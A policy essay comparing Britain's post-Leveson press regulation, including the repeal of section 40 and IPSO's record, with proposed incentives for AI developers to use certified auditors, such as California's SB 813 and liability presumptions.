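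Matt Hancock, the Culture Secretary, announced on 1 March 2018 that the government would not bring section 40 into force and would repeal it when it could. He claimed that the section would "exacerbate the problems the press face", according to the News Media Association's *Hancock*. Inforrm's *Government Abandons Leveson Part Two, Sir Brian Leveson “fundamentally disagrees”* (2018) reports that Leveson objected strongly to the cancellation of his inquiry's second part but said that as a serving judge he could not comment on section 40. The Conservatives again promised to repeal the section in 2019, won a majority, and eventually put the repeal into the Media Bill, which was mainly about broadcasting.

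The government's impact assessment compared only two options, repealing the section and doing nothing. It put the cost to business at £0, since nobody had ever used the section, and identified no risks. The Press Recognition Panel complained that this ignored what the section was for. The Panel listed three other options: bring the whole section into force, keep only the protection for members, or keep only the penalty for outsiders.

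Part of the government's reasoning was circular. It argued that bringing section 40 into force would hurt most publishers because they had not joined a recognised regulator, but the section was meant to make them join. The government's better argument was that publishers had declared they would never join. If they meant it, section 40 would have punished them without getting them to join. Nobody can tell whether they meant it, because publishers who expected the section never to take effect would have lost nothing by saying so.

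When the Commons debated the bill on 30 January 2024, some MPs proposed a compromise amendment that would have kept the protection for members and dropped the penalty for everyone else. Others wanted the government to consult on alternative incentives before the repeal could take effect. The News Media Association opposed both proposals and described any incentive to join a "state-backed regulator" as "anathema to a free press".

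The compromise would have removed the unfair half of the section, but also most of the incentive to join. In the worked example, the protection alone is worth (1 − *w*) × *C*, or £160,000 a case. After allowing for exceptions, it is worth £60,000 a year, less than the £100,000 cost of membership. It would also have been worth least to publishers confident of winning. The compromise might still have attracted investigative titles at risk of being sued by rich people, and it would have imposed no costs on publishers that stayed out.

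In the House of Lords, Earl Attlee proposed keeping section 40 and extending its protection to journalists who worked for member publishers. His amendment, printed in *Media Bill Amendments to Be Moved in Committee of the Whole House* (2024), would have met the objection that SLAPPs target individuals. Neither his amendment nor the Commons compromise became law.

The Sunday Post reported that Lord Parkinson, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, described repeal as "removing a threat to freedom of the press". Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer and former deputy editor of two national newspapers, accused the government of trying to win over the press in an election year. The timing made that suspicion reasonable, but the Conservatives had promised repeal since 2017.

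Peers were still examining the bill in committee on 22 May 2024 when news spread that the Prime Minister was about to call an election. In Hansard's *Committee (3rd Day)* (2024), Lord Foster calls it "an extremely surreal moment" and predicts that the bill will go into the "wash-up", the last few days before an election, when the parties rush through whatever they can agree on. The Lords finished the bill's remaining stages the next day, and it became law on 24 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Media Act 2024*. Press Gazette, a trade publication, reported that the government made late concessions on public service broadcasting. No concession saved any part of section 40, which section 50 of the *Media Act 2024* removes in full.

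### An incentive that depended on ministers

The repeal started automatically on 24 July 2024, after Labour had won the election. The exemplary damages rules had also started automatically, exactly a year after the Press Recognition Panel began work. But section 40, the provision most likely to change publishers' behaviour, needed a minister to bring it into force.

If Parliament had made section 40 start on the day the panel first recognised a regulator, it would have applied from 25 October 2016. Ministers would have needed a new Act to stop it, and from June 2017 until the end of 2019 they did not have the votes to pass one. Publishers would have had to choose between joining a recognised regulator and facing the costs rule. They might have challenged the law in court or held out until a friendlier Parliament repealed it, but they could not have relied on ministers not to bring it into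 force.

The two-thirds vote that protects the Charter did not cover section 40, the incentive the Charter depended on. Extending the vote to section 40 would have been hard to justify, because Parliament should be able to undo a costs rule that turns out to be unfair. An automatic start date is a smaller safeguard and easier to defend, because Parliament could still repeal the incentive, but ministers would have to win a vote first. Legislators who want AI developers to use certified auditors could include an automatic start date in their own law.

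### Prominence on social media

Since the repeal, the Press Recognition Panel has looked for an incentive that does not involve the courts. In its 2023 evidence to MPs, the panel pointed out that several laws, including the Online Safety Act 2023, give special treatment to news publishers. The Act's safety duties on online platforms do not cover recognised news publishers' content. The panel suggested limiting the status of "recognised news publisher" to members of an Approved Regulator.

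A government proposal has since given the panel another opportunity. *Watch this space* (2026), a UK consultation paper published in June, explores a law that would require social media platforms to make trustworthy news easy to find. Public service broadcasters such as the BBC would benefit, and newspapers might too. The government has not decided which publishers would count as trustworthy, but it suggests starting from the Online Safety Act's definition, which requires a publisher to have a standards code and a way of handling complaints. It also asks whether publishers should accept further responsibilities in return, such as greater transparency or stricter standards for content made with AI.

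The choice of definition will decide whether prominence becomes an incentive to join a recognised regulator. A publisher can meet the Online Safety Act's definition with a complaints procedure it runs itself, so large newspapers could gain prominence without changing anything. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes response to the Government's media Green Paper consultation* (2026) therefore asks the government to give news publishers prominence only if they belong to an Approved Regulator. The Independent Media Association, whose members belong to Impress, also wants prominence to reward publishers that accept independently enforced standards.

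Prominence has some advantages over section 40. It could bring publishers readers every day, while the costs rule mattered only to those that expected lawsuits. It would not make a newspaper pay costs in a case it had won. But publishers that stayed out would still lose readers to those that joined, and newspapers have already objected to the plan on much the same grounds as they did to section 40.

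In *Questions of Trust*, a November 2026 post for Hacked Off, Petley quotes a *Telegraph* journalist's warning of "press regulation by stealth". The post also describes a News Media Association campaign in local papers telling readers that the government wants to choose their news for them. Petley firmly opposes the publishers, but the quotations show how they are likely to fight the plan.

Ministers have kept their options open on press regulation. Asked about new legislation on press standards, the government replied on 1 June that the existing self-regulatory system was independent of government and important for press freedom (Parallel Parliament, *Press*, 2026). In September, asked about press regulation, Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, said that the government was "not neutral" on protecting the public (Taylor, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*,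 2026). Neither statement commits the government to linking prominence with recognition.

The plan may not become law soon, or at all. Press Gazette reported in June that the government would first ask platforms to act voluntarily and might legislate if they did not. The consultation closed on 31 August. techUK (2026), a trade body for technology companies, noted that ministers had left many of the main decisions to a later policy paper with no publication date.

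Reserving prominence for members of an Approved Regulator would also conflict with the government's aim of having people see a wide range of reliable news. If the big newspapers still refused to join, platforms would have no duty to promote their journalism. Ministers would then face pressure to relax the condition, and publishers that expected them to give in would have little reason to join.

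## Giving AI developers a reason to use certified auditors

The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney put forward in March 2025 would have shielded AI developers from most injury lawsuits over models that a state-approved private body had certified. The version that became law in September 2026 did not include this protection.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). These would have audited AI models and certified those that met their standards. Certification would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

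An analyst for the Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and gave an example. A company buys certified AI software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable.

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that nobody needed such a shield. Courts already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a careful developer could rely on its record. The shield would have made the most difference to developers whose MRO had set poor standards. Three advocacy groups, including TechEquity, objected that developers would have less reason to make their products safe, and said the state should simply require companies to accept regulation. The committee's analyst added that MROs competing for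 customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

Business groups also opposed the bill, despite how much it offered their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague. Both the Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that industry would have too little say in the MROs.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, unless it found evidence to the contrary. This would have given developers little extra protection, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness. The presumption would have helped developers mainly when the evidence against them was weak. Unlike the defence, it did not protect companies that merely used the model.

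The Senate Appropriations Committee considered this version in May 2025. Its analysts warned that the presumption could make court cases more complex and expensive, and the committee held the bill back on 23 May, according to Plural Policy (2025). When the bill moved again in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. A Senate floor analysis of the new version gives no reason for the change, though the objections and the likely cost to the courts are plausible explanations. TechNet then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

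In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the present wording, which makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) opposed even this. CalMatters reported its view that the clause could lead courts to expect voluntary audits. That fear is a little overstated, because the law also rules out liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards. But a claimant's lawyer could still ask why a developer had skipped an audit that its rivals had bought.

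The British press scheme also went ahead without its main incentive, section 40. Publishers fought section 40 because it would have penalised them for staying outside the scheme. California's presumption would have rewarded developers for taking part, and its most direct critics thought it too generous to developers. Section 40 became law, whereas California's legislators removed the presumption before they passed the bill.

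### Six possible incentives

Governments and markets could give developers other reasons to use certified auditors.

| Incentive | Who can remove or weaken it | Does it reward a lenient auditor? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to be audited | Legislators, or officials who do not enforce it | Yes, if the developer chooses the auditor | The Illinois duty starts in 2028 |
| Liability presumption or safe harbour | Legislators, or judges in individual cases | Yes, if every certificate gives the same protection | Legislators deleted California's before anyone could use it |
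| Costs or damages penalty for refusers | Legislators, ministers or judges | Yes, if any approved auditor will do | Britain's damages penalty attracted no large national newspaper |
| Public procurement | The department doing the buying | Less, if the buyer specifies the audit | Proposals only |
| Insurance terms | Insurers and their regulators | Least, because the insurer pays for mistakes | Experience in other industries |
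| Customer and investor demand | Nobody directly, but it can fade | Yes, if buyers cannot tell audits apart | Connecticut has authorised a pilot |

A legal duty works if the expected penalty for refusing exceeds the cost of the audit. Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small for a company with billions in revenue, although few companies would want to defy a state law openly. The FRONTIER Act's proposed penalty of up to $1 million a day would be much harder to ignore. A legal duty can also reach developers with few customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritised releasing products. They also warn that compulsory audits could burden developers without improving safety, partly because existing laws contain few standards to audit against.

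A liability presumption makes a developer less likely to lose a lawsuit, while a safe harbour rules out liability if the developer meets set conditions. Brundage and colleagues think the case for such a shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways the developer could not plausibly have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Legal protection is also a poor incentive for preventing the largest disasters, because damages beyond what a company can pay make no difference to its decisions.

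Costs penalties would be harder to introduce in the United States than in Britain, because American courts normally leave each side to pay its own lawyers. Legislators could instead let courts award higher damages against developers that had refused an audit. Britain's experience with exemplary damages is discouraging, since publishers treated the threat as too remote to matter. AI developers might also dismiss it, especially since newspapers know that someone will sue them over a story sooner or later, while a developer may never have faced a claim over a catastrophe.

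Governments could give developers a reason to be audited by making an audit a condition of sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AI bought for sensitive uses such as health and defence. The buyer could specify the level of assurance and the auditor's credentials, which would make it harder to meet the requirement with a superficial audit. But a department that badly wanted a particular model could waive the requirement, and a developer that did not sell to governments could ignore it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also suggests that a developer may risk losing government business rather than accept terms it objects to.

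Insurers could charge audited developers less or refuse to cover unaudited ones. They would want the audits to be rigorous, because they pay if the auditor misses something. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude AI harms from ordinary policies, while others sell cover designed for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which exclusions to allow, so that companies know which risks are uninsured. They expect insurance to work best for everyday risks in using AI, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A policy that pays out at most $100 million gives the insurer little reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $10 billion.

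Customers and investors could prefer audited developers even without a new law. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, expects verified companies to gain an advantage over competitors. That is most plausible when the customers are businesses that would suffer if a model failed, and less plausible when the risks fall on outsiders, as the Leveson Inquiry found with newspapers. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that market pressure will be enough in a young industry where some firms may gain by cutting corners.

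Connecticut may provide some evidence of how well market demand works as an incentive. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that the state authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026, in which companies can have their products verified against safety outcomes set by the state. If leading developers stay away, market demand will look even weaker.

Fathom used to rely on voluntary incentives for all risks, but it now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. This division is sensible, because courts and insurers can deal with ordinary injuries but a company could not pay for a catastrophe. Fathom has a stake in this debate, since it hoped to become an MRO under the 2025 bill.

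### When a lenient auditor is the better buy

An invented example shows how a liability presumption could reward the wrong auditor. A developer's model has a 10% chance each year of causing $400 million of harm. If that happens and the victims sue, the developer has a 50% chance of paying in full. A certificate from any approved auditor reduces that chance to 30%.

The developer can choose between two approved auditors. The lenient one charges $1 million a year and asks for no changes. The strict one charges $2 million and requires safety work that costs another $10 million and cuts the yearly chance of harm to 6%. The example leaves out legal fees and damage to the developer's reputation to keep the sums simple.

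| | No certificate | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of harm | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of paying if harm occurs | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Developer's expected damages | $20m | $12m | $7.2m |
| Audit fee and safety work | $0 | $1m | $12m |
| **Developer's total expected cost** | **$20m** | **$13m** | **$19.2m** |
| Victims' expected uncompensated losses | $20m | $28m | $16.8m |

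Both certificates save the developer money, but the lenient one saves far more. It also leaves victims worse off than if there were no scheme, because the model is just as dangerous and victims are less likely to be compensated.

The developer gains by choosing the lenient auditor whenever the extra cost of the strict one exceeds the damages that its safety work would avoid. If *K* is the extra cost, *d* the reduction in the chance of harm, *r* the chance of paying with a certificate and *H* the size of the harm, it chooses the lenient auditor when:

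*K* > *d* × *r* × *H*

Here, *K* is $11 million and the right-hand side is 0.04 × 0.3 × $400 million, or $4.8 million. Without the presumption, *r* would be 50% and the same safety work would save the developer $8 million. The presumption therefore makes safety work less valuable to it, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analyst feared. The strict auditor would be cheaper only if the harm exceeded about $917 million.

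The same calculation applies if several certifiers compete to approve auditors. If every certifier's approval carried the same legal benefit, a developer would look for an auditor approved by the least demanding certifier.

Judges could change the result by giving less weight to poor audits. Suppose they learned to recognise the lenient auditor's work, so that its certificate cut the developer's chance of paying only from 50% to 48%. The lenient option would then cost $20.2 million, more than having no certificate, and the strict auditor would be the cheapest choice. The clause California enacted leaves judges free to make such distinctions. It is a weaker incentive than the presumption, but it gives developers less reason to look for an easy audit.

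### Why stronger incentives invite capture

A certifier could solve this problem by refusing to approve the lenient auditor, but the developer would then have a strong reason to influence the certifier. In the example, losing the lenient auditor would raise the developer's yearly cost from $13 million to $19.2 million. Keeping that auditor approved is therefore worth $6.2 million a year to this one developer, and it might spend up to that amount on lobbying or on hiring the certifier's staff.

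The value of a lenient certifier changes with the incentive:

| Incentive in the example | Developer's lowest cost if the lenient auditor is approved | Developer's lowest cost if it is not | Value of keeping it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m, with no audit | $20m, with no audit | $0 |
| Duty to be audited, with no effect on lawsuits | $21m | $24m | $3m |
| Liability presumption | $13m | $19.2m | $6.2m |
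| Full immunity | $1m | $12m | $11m |

The tests of independence and inclusiveness are therefore in tension. Developers have little reason to capture a scheme that offers no incentive, but few will join it. An incentive strong enough to bring them all in also gives them more to gain from a weak certifier.

In the press scheme, the News Media Association lost interest in challenging Impress's recognition once the government had promised to repeal section 40. The Press Recognition Panel's decisions now make little difference to large publishers' costs, so those publishers have little reason to interfere. The Panel's record is therefore weak evidence of how a recogniser would cope if a single decision could cost a powerful company millions.

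Auditors would have reasons to influence the scheme as well. Fathom sponsored the 2025 bill while hoping to become an MRO, and it told legislators that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify. The presumption would have brought customers to whichever organisations the Attorney General approved, though Fathom's interest in approval does not show that its advice was wrong. The bill also required the Attorney General to approve at least one MRO, so if there were no good applicants, the office would have had to lower its standards.

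Taking the choice of auditor away from developers would help. Anthropic (2026) proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign highly rated ones to developers at random. If the developer in the example had an equal chance of getting either auditor, its expected cost under the presumption would be $16.1 million. Keeping the lenient auditor on the list would be worth $3.1 million, half as much as before. The developer would still benefit from a weak list, so an independent certifier would still be needed.

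A legal duty that brings no protection from lawsuits seems to do better than a presumption on both tests. It covers every developer above the threshold, and in the example it makes a lenient certifier worth less than half as much. The second advantage would disappear if a bad audit automatically stopped a model's release, because a developer might then have billions of dollars in sales at stake. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by letting the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to stop a model. That would give developers more reason to lobby the Secretary, but it would reduce the pressure on the certifier.

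### What developers supported in 2026

Some leading developers now say they want compulsory outside checks. In 2024, Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to work out the details gradually. By June 2026, it was calling for a law requiring large developers to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law being passed.

Anthropic would apply this duty to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The evaluator would test a developer's most capable models and publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of unsafe models, and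 suggests several ways to do this. It says that complying with a federal law should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law, so the duty would come without the legal reward that SB 813 once offered.

These are proposals for governments, so they do not oblige Anthropic to hire a certified auditor before a law requires it. Anthropic also supported the final version of SB 813, but that law requires nothing of developers. Its support for the Illinois law commits it to more, because that law makes audits compulsory. The company would also find it awkward to oppose a similar bill later, having argued publicly for tougher rules.

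OpenAI also supported the Illinois law. In June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation that would have large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with safety requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants federal law to build on state laws, including the one in Illinois.

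OpenAI's position leaves developers with more control than Anthropic's does. Fathom points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would set the method for audits but not the level of safety models must reach. The government would advise on dangerous models but could not block them. OpenAI has therefore backed a duty to be audited, but not a duty to use an auditor certified by someone else.

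Fathom also counts Google DeepMind as a supporter of independent verification, but the evidence for this is weaker. Fathom quotes Owen Larter, the company's head of frontier policy, calling for "a fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach to governance". A company could hold that view and still oppose compulsory audits.

The trade associations have been more hostile. TechNet told California legislators that separate state standards would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules, and the California Chamber of Commerce said much the same. Both preferred to rely on national and international standards. That position is compatible in principle with certified auditors, but it does not commit their members to hiring any.

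By the end of August 2026, CalMatters listed only the BSA as an opponent of SB 813. The bill no longer offered developers much or required anything of them. The BSA still thought it was too early for a state scheme and doubted the bill would ensure that IVOs were competent. It preferred impact assessments and risk management programmes, which companies can carry out themselves.

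## What to do when the industry refuses and builds its own body

Most large British publishers responded to the recognised system by setting up their own regulator, IPSO. It began work in September 2014 with stronger powers than the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had, but it has never used the strongest of them. Ministers have still cited its progress as a reason to leave the industry alone. AI developers could also set up their own body, which ministers could cite in the same way.

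### Where the publishers went

The industry published IPSO's rules in October 2013 and opened IPSO 11 months later. The Press Recognition Panel (PRP) did not start work until November 2014, and it recognised Impress only in October 2016. For the first two years after IPSO opened, publishers could join it but had no recognised regulator to join.

IPSO is far larger than Impress, which had 37 publications in 2017. In July 2025, IPSO (2025) said it had more than 100 member publishers with over 1,800 titles. Its chair, Lord Faulks, claims in Hansard's *The Future of News (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2025) that it regulates 95% of the printed press by circulation. Circulation is a poor guide to readership because it counts printed copies and so excludes *The Independent*, which now publishes only online.

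*The Independent*, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and London's *Evening Standard* regulate themselves, according to Press Gazette's "Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025". The *Guardian* has a readers' editor who deals with complaints. A readers' editor can be scrupulous, but the publisher decides what powers the job has.

The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and *The Independent* broke with the rest of the industry in March 2013, during the negotiations over the Charter. None of them joined a recognised regulator, although they had looked like the most promising recruits. IPSO's existence therefore cannot be the only reason the recognised system has so few members.

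The Press Recognition Panel (PRP) has reported on this gap every year. Its *PRP Annual Recognition Report February 2025* (2025) found that all the national titles had opted out, many for IPSO's "more forgiving regime". For its next report, the *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2026), the panel asked the public what encourages or discourages publishers from taking part. It asked much the same question again in October, in *PRP launches Call for Information* (2026).

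### What IPSO can do

IPSO's formal rules are a clear improvement on the PCC's. *Fragmentation of press regulation*, Oxford University Press' supplement to a textbook for journalists, sets out the differences. No serving editor sits on IPSO's 12-member board, and most members come from outside the press. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, which the PCC could not do. Publishers must send it a yearly statement about their standards, and journalists can use a confidential hotline to report pressure to break the rules.

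IPSO can also open a standards investigation, in which it can demand documents and interview journalists on tape. Since 2018 it has required its national members to offer arbitration to people with legal claims. Most of its other members, including the regional press, do not have to.

Publishers still control the rules IPSO enforces. Ten editors and five people from outside the press sit on the committee that reviews the Editors' Code, and the code can change only if the publishers agree. IPSO also cannot make a newspaper apologise.

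The most important limit is in the wording of IPSO's regulations. The industry's draft of July 2013 allowed a standards investigation where failures were "serious or systemic". By October the "or" had become "and", as Ramsay and Barnett found in *IPSO* (2021), a study highly critical of the organisation. One grave failure or a long run of smaller ones would have been enough under the July draft, but with the October wording IPSO needs signs of failures that are both grave and habitual.

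### What happens to complaints

IPSO and its critics mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about how to interpret them. The figures below come from the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (May 2026). The PRP is a party to this dispute, because the recognised system has little purpose without large publishers, and every failing at IPSO is an argument for them to join that system.

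| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints rejected or assessed | 7,876 | 6,524 | 6,284 |
| Investigated (leaving out 191 duplicates in 2025) | 364 | 307 | 364 |
| Upheld | 52 | 43 | 53 |
| Upheld, as a share of all complaints | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Upheld, as a share of those investigated | 14% | 14% | 15% |

The PRP stresses that IPSO upholds fewer than 1% of complaints. This is a weak measure of leniency, because many people may complain about one article that didn't break the code. *The Spectator* drew 469 complaints in 2025 about seven articles. IPSO rejected all 463 it counted as within its remit, according to *IPSO Annual Report*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk. Whether those rejections were right depends on what the seven articles said.

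IPSO prefers to say that 68% of its investigations in 2025 had a favourable outcome for the complainant. According to Press Gazette's breakdown of the 364 complaints, IPSO upheld 53 and turned down 62, publishers settled 193, and complainants dropped 56. The 68% is the 246 complaints that were either upheld or settled.

Counting every settlement as a success is generous to IPSO. When a publisher settles, IPSO does not rule on whether it broke the code, and the Leveson Inquiry criticised the same gap at the PCC. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), a post for the campaign group Hacked Off, argues that many people settle because the process has worn them out.

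IPSO found against the publisher in 53 of the 115 cases it decided (46%), so it does not automatically side with its members. The doubts are mostly about how it handles complaints before that stage. Sparkes and Chivers report that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025 without publishing its reasons, and that almost 1,000 people gave up. According to the Press Recognition Panel, a recent rule change also lets IPSO reject more complaints without writing to explain why.

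An outsider could check whether IPSO rejects good complaints by reading a sample of the complaints it receives, as the PRP's staff do at Impress. Without that check, we can't tell from IPSO's figures whether it filters complaints sensibly or harshly.

IPSO says it takes an average of 81 days to deal with a complaint that raises a possible breach, while Sparkes and Chivers say a ruling takes five or six months. Both could be right if IPSO's average includes complaints that were settled quickly without a ruling.

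These figures leave out some of IPSO's most useful work. In 2025 it issued 45 privacy notices, which warn newspapers that someone does not want to speak to reporters, and trained more than 800 journalists and students.

### The powers IPSO has not used

IPSO has never opened a standards investigation or fined a publisher. Impress had not fined anyone by April 2025 either, so a lack of fines proves little by itself. But Impress has only small members, whereas IPSO has had harder cases. IPSO recorded 12 breaches of the code by the *Telegraph* titles in 2025, including a front-page claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant.

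The *Jewish Chronicle* was a more serious test. IPSO had already required training at the paper in 2021. Three years later, according to IPSO's statement in InPublishing, Israeli and British media reported that the *Chronicle* had published a freelance journalist's fabricated articles about the war in Gaza. The paper removed the articles and apologised. IPSO looked into the matter, concluded that the paper had responded decisively, and published a statement in April 2025.

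IPSO had a reasonable case for stopping there, since the paper had acted quickly. But IPSO had now intervened over standards at the paper twice in four years. A formal investigation would have let it question staff and see internal documents before deciding whether the paper had a wider problem.

In August 2026 more than 50 MPs and peers asked IPSO to investigate how the media had covered Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor, before his death. Barber (2026) reports in *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate* that the media had published 249 articles about him in 22 days. Most were about allegations of plagiarism, which the university that awarded his doctorate had looked into and rejected.

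The letter asked whether the coverage as a whole was proportionate. A system that mainly takes complaints about individual articles is badly suited to answering that, because each article might comply with the code while together they still did harm. A standards investigation could look at all the articles together, but only if IPSO thought the failures might be both serious and systemic.

### The reviews IPSO commissioned

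IPSO can cite two outside reviews, both of which it commissioned. Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired civil servant, led the first in 2016. Ramsay and Barnett report that it criticised IPSO for not finding out how many breaches publishers' own complaints departments handled. Five years after the review, they found that IPSO still did not record these breaches.

Sir Bill Jeffrey, another retired civil servant, led the second review, published in 2023. IPSO says in an update that it has acted on many of the review's recommendations. For example, it has issued guidance on how prominently websites should display corrections and begun work on the use of AI in journalism. Possible new sanctions and changes to its constitution went to the board for further discussion.

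These reviews were useful, and Pilling's criticism suggests that a reviewer can be candid about the body that appointed him. But IPSO decides when to hold a review and how to respond to it. Impress, by contrast, has to meet criteria it did not write and can lose its recognition if it fails.

### Whether the threat of recognition improved IPSO

The dates give only limited support to the argument, which could be made in the Charter's defence, that it worked indirectly by frightening publishers into building something better than the PCC. The industry sent its own plan to the Leveson Inquiry in July 2012, four months before Leveson reported. Ramsay and Barnett divided that plan into 84 components and found about three-quarters of them in IPSO's governing documents. Most of IPSO's design is therefore older than the recognition scheme, and publishers probably drew it up because the inquiry was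 under way and they feared legislation.

Publishers also weakened their plan despite the threat of recognition. They changed "or" to "and" after the main parties agreed the Charter in March 2013, when political pressure was close to its height.

Arbitration is better evidence for the indirect effect, because its absence was the justification for the section 40 costs penalty. IPSO made arbitration compulsory for national titles in 2018, the year ministers announced they would repeal the section. The Culture Secretary, Matt Hancock, had also challenged IPSO to keep improving. This pressure gave publishers an obvious reason to offer arbitration, though nobody can show that they would have refused it otherwise.

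The threat may therefore have given some claimants a cheaper route to compensation. It did not get IPSO to use its powers of investigation, and a government cannot easily make an industry body do that from outside. Publishers can meet a demand for tougher rules by changing a document, but their body has to act against one of its own members to show that it will enforce those rules.

### Why IPSO has lasted

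IPSO has to satisfy ministers more than the public. When Hancock announced the plan to repeal section 40, he praised the "significant steps" IPSO had taken to show its independence. IPSO called the decision an endorsement of its role. A minister who did not want to fight the newspapers could now say that the industry had reformed itself.

Parliament has also made it easier to stay outside the recognised system. A newspaper can receive the Online Safety Act's special treatment of news publishers without joining an Approved Regulator. Ramsay and Barnett warned in 2021, two years before the Act passed, that new internet laws would treat bodies such as IPSO as guarantors of good journalism.

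IPSO provides services that people value, which also helps it survive. IPSO told Parliament that broadcasters and newspapers outside its membership choose to follow its privacy notices. It has also sent every MP a pack explaining how it can help them and their constituents. This is proper for a complaints body, but it means the politicians who could replace IPSO may have reason to be grateful to it.

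IPSO's members seem content. They agreed a new funding settlement in 2024, the year Parliament repealed section 40, according to IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*. Almost all of a newspaper's large competitors are in IPSO, so if it left for Impress it would accept closer scrutiny than they face and get little in return.

The public appears to want a regulator that the industry does not run. Cearns (2025), in *The public haven't been fooled*, describes a YouGov poll in which 54% of people wanted press regulation to be independent of both government and industry, and only 3% supported an industry-run body. Kathryn Cearns chairs the PRP, which paid for the poll. IPSO commissioned its own poll of MPs and found overwhelming support for an "independent press regulator", but Cearns notes that the question mentioned only independence from government. She also reports that most people would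 not know where to complain about a story, so few are likely to lobby ministers about which regulator a newspaper belongs to.

A scandal can still reopen the question of press regulation. Taylor reports that after Arday's death the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, was asked whether she would back it. IPSO has so far survived such moments because its supporters only have to persuade ministers to delay the new law that its critics want.

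### Leveson's options for persistent refusal

The Leveson Inquiry's *The Alternatives* discusses four options for a government if publishers rejected Leveson's plan, without formally recommending any of them.

The government could take the option Leveson described as doing nothing, which is to rely on the benefits of belonging to a recognised regulator. Even this option assumed that the courts would treat non-members less favourably over costs and damages. Parliament has since repealed the costs rule, so Britain now has less in place than that option assumed.

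An official body could instead monitor the publishers that stayed out and name those that broke the standards. Leveson thought such a body would need powers to hear complaints, investigate serious failures and demand information. The PRP's reports on IPSO are a weak version of this option, because the PRP has none of those powers over IPSO or its members and depends largely on what IPSO chooses to publish.

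The third option was a complainants' champion, which would help people sue newspapers or sue on their behalf. Leveson thought this would be expensive and only a partial solution. He also saw no good reason for the state to enforce these private rights when it left people to enforce most others themselves.

Direct regulation was the strongest option. Leveson rejected the simplest form, a law forcing every publisher to join a recognised regulator, because he thought it wrong to make a company join a body organised by other companies. Instead, a backstop regulator would apply standards directly to publishers that had not joined. It could investigate them, fine them and order corrections and apologies, but it could not stop them publishing. It would cover only influential publishers, including every national daily and Sunday paper. Size would be measured across a whole group, so that a company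 could not escape by splitting itself into small titles.

Leveson preferred this last option if the industry refused to cooperate. He thought there might need to be a "realistic prospect" of a backstop, because otherwise a big publisher could stay out without consequence and an unwilling industry would have no incentive to act. No government has created that prospect, and his prediction has proved largely accurate.

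Leveson wanted Ofcom to be the backstop regulator as well as the recogniser. He considered whether holding both jobs might lead Ofcom to reject a good regulator in order to take over its work, or to approve a bad one to avoid the unpopular job of regulating newspapers itself. He concluded that neither danger was a real difficulty, because the law could require Ofcom to aim for self-regulation and to publish its reasons.

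Publishing reasons protects better against wrongful rejection than against wrongful approval. A regulator that Ofcom wrongly rejected could go to court, but one it wrongly approved would have no reason to complain, and neither would its members. The News Media Association did challenge the approval of Impress, but the association's members had their own regulator to defend. If a recogniser approved a lenient AI certifier, the certifier, the auditors and the developers might all be happy.

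An AI scheme should therefore give the backstop to a body other than the recogniser. A recogniser that mainly checks appointments and procedure would not have the staff to audit a developer anyway. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to carry out some of the most sensitive model tests. Those bodies could also audit any large developer that failed to hire a certified auditor. Developers would then know that refusing the private scheme meant being audited by the government.

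### Possible rivals in AI

AI developers already have most of what they would need to build a body like IPSO. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research and share good practice. That work does not compete with a certifier's, but the forum would become a rival if it issued its own audit standards and developers cited them as a reason not to have official ones.

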